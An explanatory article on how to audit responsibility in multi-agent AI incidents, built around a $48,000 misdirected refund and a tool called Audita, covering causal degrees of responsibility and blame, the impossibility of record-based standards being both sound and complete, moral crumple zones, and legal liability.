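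Suppose the refund company had registered the following duties before the incident. The harm is $48,000, less anything the bank recovers.

| Party | Duty | Breach | Degree | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Request only refunds that are owed | No | 1 | Involved, not at fault |
| Planner | Pass on the account number in the customer's file | Yes, if the file it read had the right number | 1 | At fault, if so |
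| Payment agent | Pay as instructed unless the payment is on hold | No | 1 | Involved, not at fault |
| Checker | Halt payments that don't match the file | No | 0 | Cleared |
| Supervisor | Call the customer before releasing a halt | Yes, if there was no call | 1 | At fault, if so |

Audita also flags parties that accurately passed on what they received, like the payment agent. If the halt had been lost, the supervisor's row would show a breach with a degree of 0. The company could still discipline the supervisor for not calling, but couldn't say that this failure cost $48,000.

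Software must be able to check whether a party met its duty from that party's own verified messages and the inputs it had received. Another party's accusation doesn't count as evidence of a breach. If the planner's file lookup is missing from the log, the auditor can't tell whether the planner misread the number or copied one that was already wrong, and has to leave open whether the planner breached its duty.

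### How well Audita did

In one set of tests, Du and Chen planted faults in a system where a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. They scored each method by adding up the differences between the degrees it reported and the true ones, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |
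| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita, without duties | 0.408 |
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |

Audita did no worse without the correct answers. The difference of 0.011 is well within the variation between test sets, but it also has a cause. When a solver follows every duty and still gets a sum wrong, the version given the correct answers counts this as a breach, while the true score counts it as an honest mistake.

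The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen's true scores count duties and allow several causes, while the judge can name only one agent. The judge therefore loses points whenever two agents share responsibility. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver's error and the aggregator's failure to catch it were joint causes, so the judge might have named the solver correctly and still scored badly. Removing the duties from Audita raised its error to 0.408, so most of its advantage over the judge came from the duties, not from the causal calculation alone. With the smallest model tested, the Shapley value beat Audita, by 0.041 to 0.111.

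Du and Chen also simulated more than 1,000 factory accidents, with structures drawn largely from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita recovered the planted responsibility exactly in all five main types, including shared causes, pre-emption and omissions, while the judges' average error was between 0.303 and 0.343. Since the accidents follow the same formal definitions as Audita, a perfect score shows that the software calculates correctly, but not that a human investigator would agree.

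The results are more telling for the 300 accidents caused by something outside anyone's control. Audita assigned no blame in these cases, but the language-model judges named someone in every run, although their instructions allowed "NONE" as an answer. The judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, but Shen and colleagues' newest judges similarly tended to find mistakes in successful runs.

In another 74 accidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because somebody had failed to order a halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless their instructions included the person who had failed to order the halt among the candidates. An auditor who does use a model should therefore give it a list of everyone with a duty, including those who never appear in the log.

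Audita has no such advantage when nobody can re-run the incident. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model. The exact calculation also takes roughly twice as long with each additional candidate. It took 0.92 seconds for eight interacting candidates and 62 seconds for 14, which is fine for one refund but not for an incident involving fifty agents.

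### Proving innocence and proving guilt

Audita's guarantees again assume that nobody steals a signing key, that every influence goes through the recorded channel, and that the company can re-run every component exactly. The refund company can't do that last part if it rents its models. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in a simulation outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility. It didn't assign the missing share to anyone else in any of 1,200 runs, but the people it belonged to were held less responsible than they should have been.

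Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a party at fault if its own verified conduct met its registered duties. This follows because a finding of fault requires a breach, and only the party's own conduct can establish one. The result protects people against colleagues who turn their innocent acts into causes of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, the victim's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found the victim at fault.

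Guilt is different. Call a standard of breach *sound* if it never condemns anyone who kept to their duties, and *complete* if it catches everyone whose wrong output caused harm. No standard based only on the record can be both if honest mistakes are possible:

1. Take a party that follows every duty, makes an honest mistake and causes harm.
2. A sound standard must clear it, because it kept to its duties.
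3. A complete standard must catch it, because its wrong output caused the harm.
4. No standard can do both.

If the customer's file contained the wrong account number and the planner copied it faithfully, the auditor could catch the error only by knowing the customer's real account, which isn't in the record. More generally, Du and Chen show that to close the gap, a standard would have to decide whether every output was correct, so the auditor would need to check the agents' answers independently.

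"Innocent" here therefore means only that the record contains no breach of the party's registered duties. A party with no registered duties is innocent by default, even if it behaved foolishly.

### Where the stated reason comes in

The reason for the release doesn't change whether the release caused the loss. The click would have sent the same money to the same account whether it followed a long phone call, a guess or a bribe, so the supervisor's degree stays at 1.

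The reason matters when deciding whether the supervisor breached a duty. If the company's rule required a call and there was none, the supervisor broke the rule, even if the entry records one. If the rule only required a supervisor to look at the halt, the missing call didn't breach it. The false entry could still breach a separate duty to keep accurate records, but that breach wouldn't have caused the loss unless somebody else, such as a second approver, read the five words and relied on them. In that case, writing them would be a separate event with its own degree of responsibility.

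It also matters for good faith, which depends on what the supervisor believed. Chockler and Halpern account for belief with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is a person's average degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

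Releasing the refund causes a loss only if the account is wrong, so the supervisor's degree of blame is the probability they gave to that. If they thought that only one halt in 50 caught a real error, their degree of blame is 0.02. If the company's figures showed that three in ten did, a supervisor who had read them would have had a degree of 0.30.

Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer may argue about what somebody should have known rather than what they knew. Their example is a doctor who didn't know about a drug's side effects but could have looked them up. The supervisor's stated reason is some evidence of what they believed, though weak evidence if they pasted it in. Whether they should have known better depends on what the company had told them and what the screen showed.

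### The person at the end of the chain

A serious objection to assigning responsibility this way is that the blame may fall on a human operator who had little control over what the automated system did. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

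The supervisor in the refund case fits the description well. They were the last person who could have stopped the payment, and their name is on the release. But they didn't choose the planner, decide how often the checker raises false alarms, or design the screen, which may not have shown the customer's own account number. Somebody else may also have set an hourly target for how many halts the supervisor had to clear.

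Du and Chen's results suggest that the formal method could make this worse. In their mathematics tests, the aggregator came near the end of the chain and had a duty to combine the solvers' answers properly. It was a joint cause of nearly every failure, because anyone who should catch others' errors becomes a but-for cause whenever they miss one. A company could exploit this by giving the last person in the chain a duty to check everything.

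The reply is that a company can assign duties upstream too. For refunds, it could register these:

- The team that runs the checker must keep false alarms below an agreed rate.
- Whoever designs the release screen must show the account on the payment and the account in the customer's file.
- The operations manager must allow enough time for a phone call on every large refund.
- The supplier of the planner must report known problems with copying numbers.

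If the screen showed only one account number, the auditor could report a breach by the screen's designer and use a replay or an experiment to test how often supervisors catch the error when they see both numbers. The supervisor might still be partly at fault.

This reply works only if somebody registers the upstream duties. The company writes the list and has an interest in leaving its own managers off it. The choice of duties strongly affects the verdict. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must come with the standard used to reach it. An outside auditor should also test the case against a second list of duties, drawn up by someone who doesn't work for the company. If the supervisor is at fault under the company's list and the screen's designer is at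 fault under the other, the report should give both findings.

### Legal liability

Even a well-founded finding of fault doesn't determine who pays. Du and Chen intend Audita's verdict as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a division of legal liability. In the kinds of incident they study, their causal test identifies the same causes as a test from tort law, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Courts also consider other factors, such as whether the harm was foreseeable and whether an employer is liable for an employee's actions.

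The planner and the supervisor each have a degree of 1, but that doesn't justify charging each of them half of the $48,000. The planner can't pay or be sued, so any claim over its mistake would be against the company that configured it or the firm that supplied it, and would depend on their contract. The company may well have to bear the supervisor's part of the loss too.

Chockler and Halpern's measures also leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter for moral judgement. The measures would assign a supervisor who released the refund to help a fraudster the same degree of responsibility as one who released it out of habit.
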